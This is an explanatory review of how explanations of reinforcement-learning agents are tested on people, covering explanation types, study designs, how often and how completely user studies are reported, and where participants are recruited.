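# User studies of explanations of AI agents: who takes part, how many, and what the results can show

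## What is an explanation of an AI agent, and how is it tested on people?

An explanation of an AI agent is a text, picture, chart or video that helps a person understand why the agent acts as it does or what it will do next. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or a robot arm that clears a table. Many agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Most of these now choose their actions with neural networks that nobody can read directly. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that builds explanations for agents that learn this way. It is part of explainable AI (XAI), which covers all kinds of AI output, from loan decisions to readings of medical images. Researchers can test whether an explanation works by running a user study, in which they show the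 explanation to people and record their answers, actions and opinions.

### A small agent

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world that supplies most of the vocabulary. An agent moves over a grid of squares. It has to pick up a coloured key, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. The state is what the agent can observe at one moment: where it stands, which key it holds, where the locks and the ice are. An action is one move, such as *right*. After an action the agent may receive a reward, a number that comes from the reward function its designers wrote. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less.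 With r<sub>i</sub> for the reward at step i and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total from time t onwards, or return, is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

Suppose the lock is worth 10 points, γ is 0.9, and the agent has the blue key and can take either of two routes. Going right reaches the blue lock in four moves, but the second move crosses ice, with a 5% chance of losing 20 points. Going up takes eight moves and avoids the ice. The lock is then worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 by the short route and 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 by the long one, and the ice reduces the short route's value by 20 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.90 on average. The short route therefore has the higher expected return, 6.39 compared with 4.78, so a well-trained agent goes right. Researchers write the agent's estimate of this return as Q(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action.

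A system that turns down a loan application makes one prediction from one input, and an explanation can point at parts of that input. The agent's reasons for moving *right* onto the ice are more spread out. It picked up the blue key some moves ago, the blue lock is still several moves away, and the reward function makes a quick finish worth a small risk. That trade-off isn't shown on the grid, so someone who sees only the step onto the ice may well take it for a mistake. Gajcin and Dusparic also note that some methods for explaining predictions rely on the model's training data set, for which a reinforcement-learning agent has no natural equivalent.

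### Six kinds of explanation

Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions or the whole policy. Six kinds of explanation recur in user studies, and the grid world can illustrate all of them.

- A saliency map brightens the parts of the picture that most affected the agent's choice, here perhaps the blue lock and the ice.
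- A reward decomposition splits the forecast by type of reward: for *right*, 7.29 from the lock and −0.90 from the ice; for *up*, 4.78 and nothing.
- A policy summary is a short set of selected clips of behaviour, such as the agent at several forks beside ice.
- A causal or "why not" explanation compares the consequences of the chosen action with those of another: going up would have opened the lock four moves later.
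- A counterfactual describes a small change to the state that would have changed the action: with the red key in hand, the agent would have gone up, towards the red lock.
- A natural-language rationale is a sentence such as a player might give: "I have the blue key, so I am taking the quickest way to the blue lock."

To make a saliency map, software can blur or remove one part of the image at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. The map covers only the present state, and if it highlights a patch of ice, it doesn't show whether the agent is avoiding the ice or accepting the risk. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports the view that saliency is insufficient for explaining such agents because the conclusions people draw from it are highly subjective. Reward decomposition does show the trade-off, but before training, designers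 must divide the reward into meaningful types c, so that R(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> R<sub>c</sub>(s, a). The agent then learns a separate forecast Q<sub>c</sub> for each type.

Policy summaries depend on how someone picks the clips. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir that Gajcin and Dusparic describe, scores each state by the gap between its best and its worst action, I(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a). If *right* and *up* are the only moves at the fork, the gap is 1.61. On open floor, where a wrong step makes almost no difference, the gap is close to zero, so the summary leaves those moments out.

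The best-known "why not" explanations are of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from a graph, specified in advance, of which quantities in the game influence which others, and fits the strength of each link while the agent trains. To explain why the agent did not build barracks, the method compares the actual state, which has one supply depot, with a simulated state that has three, in which barracks would have been the right choice. The resulting explanation is that the agent aims to have more depots because they help it destroy enemy units and buildings. Writers often confuse these contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, distinguishes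 them by the question they answer, which is "why not that?" for contrastive explanations and "how could it become that?" for counterfactual ones.

Rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they also need the most caution. Some systems learn to produce them from examples of people explaining actions, so a rationale may be what a person would have said and have little to do with how the agent chose the action. Milani and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible but invalid, and that the trust they create is then unfounded.

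### Who the explanation is for

A developer wants to find and fix faults. An operator, such as a doctor who gets treatment advice from an agent, must decide when to rely on it. A teammate works alongside the agent and needs to know what it is about to do. An affected person, such as the patient, may want to contest the result. *Towards Human-centered Design* also includes business owners and regulators, who check whether a system complies with the rules.

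One explanation of an agent rarely suits everyone. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small game in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons. The agent controls the soldier and a person controls a farmer. If the person is told that the soldier is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, they know to move closer and carry on farming. That message is of little use to a developer who suspects that the soldier has learned to value killing skeletons above protecting farmers. A chart of Q-values for every possible move would help the developer more but would be no use to the farmer. Gyevnar and Towers conclude that an explanation built for debugging will not help end users judge how far to trust an agent. They support this with argument and illustration, without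 an experiment, but it is hard to disagree with. Existing methods lean heavily towards developers and experts, to whom Gajcin and Dusparic assign nine of the twelve types of method they tabulate. They assign the other three to everybody.

### A user study from start to finish

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether saliency maps and reward decomposition, drawn as bars, help people without AI training understand an agent in a simple strategy game. The agent, a tank, had to attack something in one of four quadrants of a map at each of 14 decision points.

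The researchers first recruited participants through an online survey at Oregon State University, which 208 people answered, and 124 took part in the study. They turned away computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, since the explanations were for non-experts. Recruiting the wrong people can spoil a study without anyone noticing. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, gives the example of an interface that explains loan decisions to bank customers. Computer science students alone would be the wrong sample for testing it, because they may already know how such explanations work.

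Two ethics committees approved the study. Researchers normally also obtain each participant's consent first, then train them, because people cannot judge an explanation of a game they do not understand. Anderson and colleagues gave a 20-minute hands-on tutorial with three practice decisions. They described saliency maps as showing where the AI's eyeballs fall, and reward bars as showing the AI's prediction of its future score.

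At each decision, participants saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and said why. They then saw the agent's action, with whatever explanation their group received. After the last decision, they described in their own words how the agent made its choices, filled out a questionnaire and received $20. Two researchers independently labelled the ideas in a fifth of these descriptions and agreed more than 80% of the time, so one researcher labelled the rest alone. A rubric gave points for each label, producing a score that stands for the person's mental model, their internal picture of how the agent works.

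Most studies of agents combine a task with ratings. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to predict what an Atari agent will do from a readable version of its policy, which they can get right or wrong, and separately to rate their trust in agents on a 5-point scale, which has no right answer. The rating items in *CausalXRL* (2026) are typical. They cover whether the explanations helped people understand the agents, whether they were satisfying and contained enough information, and whether people felt able to anticipate the next moves.

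An online study follows the same steps in less time. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested explanations in automated planning with participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to do short tasks. After giving consent, participants watched a 90-second video, saw a toy example and had ten minutes to try the tool. They then did the real task and filled in a questionnaire. They earned £4.20, plus a bonus of up to £5 for good results.

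Researchers usually drop some participants before the analysis. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) kept 38 of 41 people after attention checks, which are questions that identify people who aren't reading. *Exploring Plan Space* kept the 131 people who reached the end, completed at least two rounds of planning and opened the explanation interface at least once. The last rule is understandable, but it selects people by what they did after being assigned to a group. If one version of the tool discourages more people, those who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike.

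The last part of a test is the comparison. Anderson and colleagues compared four conditions: saliency maps, reward bars, both, and neither. People who saw both scored significantly higher on the mental-model rubric than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. The answers also differed in content. The agent had learned to exaggerate the danger of hitting its own side in its forecasts, a fault that hardly showed in its behaviour. Eight participants noticed this fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Eight is a small number, but an average score would not show this kind of difference.

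### Conditions and controls

Anderson and colleagues ran a between-subjects study, in which each person sees only one condition. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a within-subjects design with a real robot arm, so each person went through every condition. Participants gave the robot corrective demonstrations under three kinds of request for help, so that the researchers could compare explanations of what the robot had failed to learn with watching it go wrong.

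Within-subjects studies need fewer people because each participant is compared with themselves, so they suit groups that are hard to recruit, such as radiologists. But what participants learn in one condition can carry over to the next. Someone who learns from reward bars that an agent tries to avoid hitting its allies still knows this when they see the saliency maps. Researchers vary the order of conditions to spread this carry-over evenly, or change the task between conditions. Mixed designs vary one factor between people and another within them. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, slightly more than 55% of the studies are between-subjects, about 30% are within-subjects and about 15% are mixed. The proportions vary between literatures. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of saliency maps, finds that 47.6% are mixed, 22.1% are between-subjects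 and 22.1% are within-subjects.

Every study should include a control condition with no explanation. If a study only compares explanations with each other, one will score best even when all of them are useless or harmful. A control is particularly important for agents because people learn a lot just by watching them. Anderson's control group saw every action and its effect on the score, so the explanations could show a benefit only by adding to what people learned from watching 14 rounds. In the saliency-map review, 55.9% of the studies had a control with no explanation.

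Comparing an explanation with no explanation does not show whether its content made the difference. *Towards Human-centered Design* cites findings that even meaningless or random explanations can make people think better of a system. It also cites a finding that bare numbers led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. Some studies therefore add a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the agent. If the real explanation gets no better ratings than the placebo, people were responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

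### Three levels of evaluation

A good result is stronger evidence when the test is closer to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three levels of testing in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and much of the field has adopted them.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors might make diagnoses with a system's help. Researchers then measure whether the explanation served its purpose, such as helping the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing it with explanations that human colleagues write for the same task. This type of evaluation provides the strongest evidence but is the most expensive.

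Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people using a simplified task. Lay participants can stand in for experts, which makes larger samples affordable. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the system's output, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. Examples include studies in which students predict the moves of a tank in a purpose-built game, and those that give game tasks to crowd workers, which Bekkemoen (2023) describes as the typical case in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*. Such a study can show that people understand an explanation, but it does not by itself show that the explanation would help an operator under pressure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* cautions that even slight differences between the test task and the real one may invalidate the finding.

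In functionally grounded evaluation, a computer scores the explanation, and no people take part. The score measures a formal property such as sparsity (how few parts the explanation has) or fidelity (how closely it matches what the agent does). Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this method most appropriate for kinds of explanation that have already passed a test with people. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

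## How often are explanations of agents tested on people, and how fully are the tests reported?

In *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents and found that 17 had no test with users. Three others had a test but gave few details about it, such as where the participants came from, how many there were, or whether they knew any machine learning. Later surveys cover far more papers, and user studies are still uncommon in them. The share depends a good deal on how the surveyors count, and the most striking published figure, under 1% for XAI as a whole, is almost certainly too low.

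### Twenty-five papers on reinforcement learning

Wells and Bednarz searched four digital libraries for "reinforcement learning" together with terms such as "explainable", "black box" and "visual analytics". They got 520 results, or 404 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 69 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 20 by reading the full papers. They added five more from the reference lists of papers they had already read, for a total of 25. Fifteen of the 25 papers dated from 2019, and 16 used video games.

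The review's counts are inconsistent by one paper. Besides the 17 untested papers, Wells and Bednarz name nine that had some kind of test: the three they fault and six with samples of 3 to 191 people. That makes 26, but their table lists only 25 different papers. Either 16 papers were untested or one was counted as both tested and untested. That paper may be DQNViz, a tool for inspecting an agent that plays the Atari game *Breakout*. Its only testers were deep-learning experts who had helped to build it, and a strict reader might not call that a user test. The discrepancy makes little difference, since the share of tested papers is 36% if 16 were untested and 32% if 17 were.

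Some of the untested papers had no obvious need for participants. One sets out a conceptual framework for summarising agents, with no working system to test. Another describes a formal method for checking that network controllers meet their requirements, and a third compares an agent's play in *Space Invaders* with the strategies of expert human players. But others make claims about human readers. One paper describes its method's output as "human readable source code", but Wells and Bednarz found no test of how well anyone could read it. RS-Rainbow highlights the regions of an Atari screen that matter to the agent, though its developers had not yet studied whether the highlighting helps non-experts understand or debug the agent.

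### The three papers with missing details

Pynadath, Barnes and colleagues (2018) used a simulated robot that scouts an area and advises human teammates, for instance to put on armour before entering a building. They varied how much the robot disclosed about its beliefs, its reasoning and the reliability of its sensors. Wells and Bednarz report that explanations could improve performance and trust, but that those that left people unsure what to do next were no better than no explanation. Readers need the number of participants to interpret that last result, because a small study could easily have missed a real benefit, whereas the same result in a large study would suggest that such explanations don't help.

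In the experiment by Tabrez and Hayes (2019), people played a Sudoku-style game with an agent that worked out which rule they had missed. The agent warned both groups of mistakes, but explained to only one group which rule the move would break. That group found the agent more helpful, useful and intelligent than the control group did. The remaining paper, by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), is about coaching people through explanations of rewards.

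Some of these three papers are better examples of poor reporting than others. The work by Pynadath and colleagues is a book chapter, and researchers often use chapters to summarise experiments they have described in full elsewhere. The paper by Tabrez and Hayes is only three pages long, which leaves little room for a methods section. Wells and Bednarz had set out to exclude extended abstracts and other short papers, so this one may not have belonged in their review. Tabrez and Hayes's paper with Agrawal, from the same conference and year, is nine pages long. Because the two papers share authors and a subject, they may well describe the same experiment.

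Wells and Bednarz also criticize the three papers in a single sentence, without saying which details each one lacks. Yet they present the lack of detail about human experiments as their primary finding. The finding may be true of the field, but three papers, and perhaps only two experiments, are weak evidence for it.

### Later counts

In a much larger survey of XRL, Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23%), and notes that Milani and colleagues had also remarked on their scarcity. If the true rate had been 23% all along, a sample of 25 papers could well have included eight or nine with user studies by chance, so the difference doesn't show that testing has declined since 2021.

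Operators most need to know whether explanations help people make better decisions. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) looked at work published between 2017 and 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure this.

The counts for XAI in general vary more. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 23 included empirical testing, but Wells and Bednarz summarise the same source as finding that behavioural experiments were rare. Four of the 23 papers cited relevant social science, and one built a model on it. Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in three relied entirely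 on anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples chosen to look convincing, and one in five involved users.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) published the most recent count in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included user studies.

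| Count | Papers | Share with a user test | Who judged each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, as Suh and colleagues report it | 23 from one XAI workshop | 0% | The reviewers |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on XRL | 32–36% | The reviewers |
| Nauta and colleagues, as Suh and colleagues report it | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% | The reviewers |
| Saulières | 238 on XRL | 23% | The reviewer |
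| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% | A language model |

The 11% figure is less reliable than it looks. To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 88%. The survey had 20 different questions, so perhaps one or two of those 25 concerned user studies. Because user studies are rare, even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model misclassified just 5% of the papers without a user study as having one, nearly 30 of the 68 or so that it counted would be false positives. It could also have missed some user studies. But whether a paper contains a user study is a fairly easy question, so the model may have been more accurate on it than on average.

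The choice of conferences also matters, since Moshkovitz and colleagues did not survey venues for human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common. At the machine-learning conferences, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, or fidelity. A researcher can measure faithfulness overnight on a computer, whereas a user study needs money, recruitment and usually ethics approval. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest cost and speed as likely reasons for the low figure, but their evidence is anecdotal. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Only four (11.8%) had run a user study, and 44.1% said that one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

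These figures are shares of papers. The share of methods tested on people could be higher, because one group may publish an algorithm without a user study and another may test it later. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) includes Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS summaries as a condition in its Pacman survey. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept functional evaluation for immature methods, so a paper without a user study isn't necessarily bad, but it can't support a claim that people understand its explanations.

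### Is it really fewer than 1%?

Suh and colleagues set out to estimate how much of the XAI literature includes evidence from people. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. In 253 of these, the title or abstract also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people with a background in XAI assessed each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found no human evaluation in 109. The remaining 128 papers, 0.7% of the original 18,254, included one.

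The second search can miss user studies because its list of words does not include "study" or "participants". A paper whose abstract reads "we ran a user study with 120 participants" counts as untested if the abstract contains none of the listed phrases. So does any paper that describes its user study only in the body of the text, which is common when the study is a small addition to a technical paper. Reviewers in medicine also face this problem. The screening rules in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cover papers that never explicitly mention a user study but whose results suggest that there was one.

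The 0.7% assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers contains a test, but nobody read them. All 128 papers with tests came from the 253 that explicitly mentioned humans, so the search cannot give a rate for the rest. Suh and colleagues overlook this when they write that fewer than 8 of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people.

Other reviewers have found many more user studies than 128:

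- Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, list 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022, of which 190 date from 2020 or later.
- Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyse 607.
- *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 52 publications with user studies on saliency maps alone.
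- *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* draws its 97 papers from only nine venues.

The collections overlap, and some of their papers may fall outside the 18,254, but the true number still seems very unlikely to be close to 128.

The total of 18,254 includes papers that mention transparent AI without proposing any explanation, and papers by scientists who use XAI to make discoveries in their own data. Suh and colleagues agree that such discoveries may not need a user study, since experts in the field can check them directly, but they believe these cases are a small minority. The total also leaves out papers on agents that use only the term "explainable reinforcement learning" and never mention explainable AI or machine learning.

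Suh and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, replying that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share of tested papers would still be only 7%. That is a fair defence of their main point, and the 607 papers of Pičulin and colleagues would come to just 3.3% of the same total. But reviewers who look at every paper in a smaller sample mostly find more than 7%, with the workshop papers of 2017 the exception. A more reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a third of papers proposing or studying explanations include some test on people, with XRL at around a quarter. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30% or 40%, which would have been about right for the papers in Wells and Bednarz's review.

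The team read 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 46% of them had no human evaluation of the explanations. In some, the researchers claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. In others, people had supplied training data or labels for comparison but had never seen an explanation. These are different failings, and mentioning human feedback on training data is not necessarily misleading. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to help much. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' complaint about the lack of testing, and five of those eleven had no human evaluation themselves.

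### What the tested papers leave out

Of the 128 papers that tested explanations on people, 13 (about one in ten) did not report how many people took part, so readers cannot use the sample size to judge how far to trust the results. Another three gave only an approximate number. This is much better evidence of poor reporting than the three papers in Wells and Bednarz's review, although it covers XAI in general, not agents specifically.

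Suh and colleagues also found many papers that did not disclose the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or their relationship to the researchers. The relationship matters because the researchers' colleagues and students may have reasons to call a method good and may already know how it works. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which domain experts were vastly overconfident in their understanding of methods they had helped to design.

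Some explanations were tested in ways they could hardly fail. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others had people choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. A weak comparison is acceptable if the study also includes a strong one. In a study covered by Wells and Bednarz's review, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) had a system generate rationales for an agent that plays *Frogger*, and compared them with random rationales and with ones prepared by people. The generated rationales beat the random ones on every rating and came close to the human ones without surpassing them. A comparison with only the random rationales would have made the system look like a clear success.

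Pičulin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing a far larger collection of 607 papers. They found that most had failings in reproducibility, in the discussion of limitations, or in the use of baselines and placebo explanations, and that participants and tasks were often a poor match for real users and settings. The lack of baselines is worse in some areas than in others, since more than half of the saliency-map studies in the previous section had a control condition with no explanation.

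To reproduce a user study of an agent, other researchers need a good description of the participants. They also need the trained agent, or at least recordings of the episodes that people watched, because two agents trained on the same game can behave quite differently. Only four of the 25 papers in Wells and Bednarz's review linked to their code.

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that good reporting can fit in an ordinary conference paper. Participants answered questions about teams of search-and-rescue robots. The researchers give the participants' age groups, which add up to 116 people, and mention attention checks and ethics approval. They state four hypotheses and put the questionnaire and interface in an appendix. The hypotheses help readers see which results the researchers were looking for. This matters because researchers who measure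 performance and half a dozen ratings can nearly always find something that improved.

### What a report has to state

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of explanations in interactive systems, calls for standard reporting guidelines so that readers can compare studies. A report on a test of an agent's explanations would need to include at least the facts below. Each fact supports a particular inference that readers would otherwise have to guess at.

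- Where the participants came from. A result describes the kind of people who took part, and the source is often the only clue to who they were. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether they resembled the intended users.

- How many people the researchers recruited, excluded and analysed, separately for each condition. Suppose 50 people see an explanation and 50 do not, and half of each group would understand the agent anyway. The explanation is confusing, and 20 of the people who don't understand the agent give up on it. Among the 30 who remain, 25 understand the agent, or 83%, compared with 50% in the control group. The explanation taught nobody anything, but it appears to work very well. The numbers of dropouts would reveal the problem at once.

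- The size of each condition. A total of 120 participants could mean two groups of 60 or six groups of 20. The difference between two group averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 0.18 standard deviations with groups of 60 and 0.32 with groups of 20. The same observed difference can therefore be convincing in one design and unremarkable in the other.

- Pay, including any bonus for correct answers, and how long the study took. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants received $3.75 for about 10 minutes. In the Pacman survey of *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they could earn an extra 30 cents for each agent that they answered correctly. People with nothing to gain from a right answer may not study an explanation closely. If it then shows no benefit, a reader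 who doesn't know the pay can't tell a poor explanation from a lack of effort.

- How the researchers screened participants. Besides attention checks, they may use a quiz on the rules to remove people who haven't understood the game. A hard quiz also leaves a group of quick learners. An explanation that works for them may not work for the people who failed, so a report should describe the quiz and say how many it turned away.

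- Participants' technical background and any connection with the researchers. The three experts who tested DQNViz had helped to develop it. Their success with the tool is no evidence that a newcomer could use it, and readers can see this only because the connection is on record.

- The task, including the possible answers and what people could see while answering. In *Experiential Explanations*, participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down, so guessing alone would be right about half the time. With four possible answers it would be right about a quarter of the time. A score of 55% is thus close to worthless in one task and quite good in the other. It also matters whether the explanation stays on the screen. If it does, people may simply be reading the answer off it, and a high score doesn't show that they learned anything about the agent.

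- The exact questions. The Pacman survey asked people whether "the videos helped me to recognize agent strategies", and its authors reproduce the survey screens, so readers can see that this item records an opinion. A paper that reports only a high score for "understanding" leaves open whether participants answered questions about the agent correctly or just felt that they understood it.

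## Where do the participants come from?

Researchers who test explanations of agents usually recruit participants from their own university or from a crowd platform such as Prolific. A laboratory is the place where a test happens, though it is often counted as a third source of participants. The people tested there may well be students. In the laboratory study by Anderson and colleagues, 119 of the 124 participants gave a university major, and the other five did not disclose one. It is clearer to ask separately whether a study's participants were students or crowd workers and whether a researcher was in the room.

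Where participants come from matters far more when researchers make claims about "users" or "non-experts" in general than when they only want to know which of two explanations works better for the people tested. In the second case, random assignment tends to make the groups similar, whoever the participants are.

### University participants

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) tested saliency maps on 31 students at Oregon State University. The researchers had trained two agents to copy an expert player of the Atari game *Breakout*. For one agent, extra pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's most likely move. The other agent saw random values in those pixels, so it had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching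 them play.

All 31 students first watched clips of the two agents without saliency maps, then watched the same clips with the maps. After each viewing, they said which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the agent that had learned from the game itself rose from 11 (35.5%) without the maps to 18 (58.1%) with them. The number who chose the agent that relied on hints fell from 15 to 8, and five students couldn't tell either time.

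Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and readers can't work one out from the totals. If seven students switched to the right agent and none switched away, the improvement would be significant (p ≈ 0.016). If ten switched to it and three switched away, the totals would be the same but the improvement would not be significant (p ≈ 0.09). The fixed order also favours the maps, because everyone had already seen the clips once before seeing them with the maps. But the students' comments suggest that the maps made the difference. They generally wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

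The researchers call these students non-experts but do not report how old they were, what they were studying, how they were recruited or whether they were paid. Their field of study matters because a student who has taken a machine-learning course already knows that an agent that responds to irrelevant pixels has probably learned the wrong thing.

Jonathan Dodge and Alan Fern, two members of that team, also worked on the laboratory study by Anderson and colleagues, which took place at the same university. The researchers screened out people with AI training, which made the sample less expert, but it was still unusual. Of the 124 participants, 63 were studying engineering and 97 counted as gamers, meaning they had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The test used a simplified game of this kind.

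Saliency maps and reward bars together had improved people's descriptions of the agent, but they did not consistently improve predictions at the 14 decision points. Accuracy varied widely between the points, and no group improved with practice. At three points, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Using both explanations also took a lot of time. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others, and the group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

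Testing participants in person does not guarantee a well-controlled study. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*) recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh but did not state whether they were students. Participants watched projected video clips of an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* and wrote their answers on paper. Saliency maps did not help them predict the agent's next move. Iyer and colleagues suspect that too little training and the limits of group testing weakened the results. Participants working alone online could have gone at their own pace.

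Anderson and colleagues placed people in two-hour sessions according to when they were free, then randomly chose a condition for each session, so everyone in a session saw the same kind of explanation. If evening sessions attract different people from morning ones, or if one person's question helps the rest of the room, this affects only the condition assigned to that session. Online studies can easily avoid this problem by assigning each person to a condition separately.

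### Crowd workers

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent on 120 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), with 30 in each of four conditions. One group saw video of the game with no explanation. Another saw explanations from an earlier method, which showed the features of the game an action was likely to affect. The third group saw short causal explanations, and the fourth saw more detailed ones.

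After a short training phase, participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it had not taken another. They then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum score was 16. The average score was 10.90 with short causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with the earlier method, and 8.53 with no explanation. Participants given short explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given the earlier method (p = 0.034). Participants given detailed explanations did not score significantly higher than either of those groups.

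The averages for the two weaker groups look very low, because someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. When the researchers gave no points for that answer, the averages hardly changed, so people rarely chose it. With that scoring, the short causal explanations raised the average from about 4.2 correct answers out of eight to about 5.5, which is a useful gain, though people were still wrong about a third of the time.

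In their abstract, Madumal and colleagues also claim better results on trust, but none of the four trust ratings in the paper differed significantly between conditions. They suggest that people may need more contact with an agent before they trust it, or that this one was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case it is good that no condition produced significantly higher trust.

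The recruitment details are more complete than in most papers. Workers received $8.50 for about 40 minutes. There were 82 men and 36 women, and ages ranged from 19 to 59, with an average of 34. The researchers accepted only people in the United States, to control for language. They describe three checks for removing careless or confused workers but do not say how many they removed.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) recruited 70 people through Prolific for *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. The control group had 33 people, and the other 37 saw explanations. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the world will change after an action. The researchers added a second model that works backwards from an action, generating a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose it.

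Participants watched a virtual robot fail to make coffee properly in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had changed the robot's surroundings after training, either by removing an object it didn't need or by moving, blocking or removing one it needed. Both groups saw a video and four snapshots. The explanation group also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then had to identify the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

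Across all four scenarios, 65% of the answers in the explanation group were correct, compared with 27% in the control group. Singh and colleagues tested this total as if every answer came from a different person, although each person gave four. The conclusion does not depend on this assumption, because the difference was also significant in each scenario separately. In the hardest scenario, where the missing object was irrelevant to the recipe, 10 of 37 people with explanations found the cause, compared with 1 of 33 without them.

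These effects are large, but the task suited the explanation very well. Participants saw a picture of what the agent expected next to a picture of what it encountered, so they could find the answer by spotting the difference. The study shows that the generated pictures contain the right information, but it does not test whether people could predict what the robot would do in a kitchen they had never seen.

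People who saw the explanations also reported more satisfaction, lower mental workload and more trust (p ≈ 0.034), and they took no longer to do the task. The extra trust may not have been deserved, since the researchers had deliberately trained brittle agents and participants had just watched them go wrong four times.

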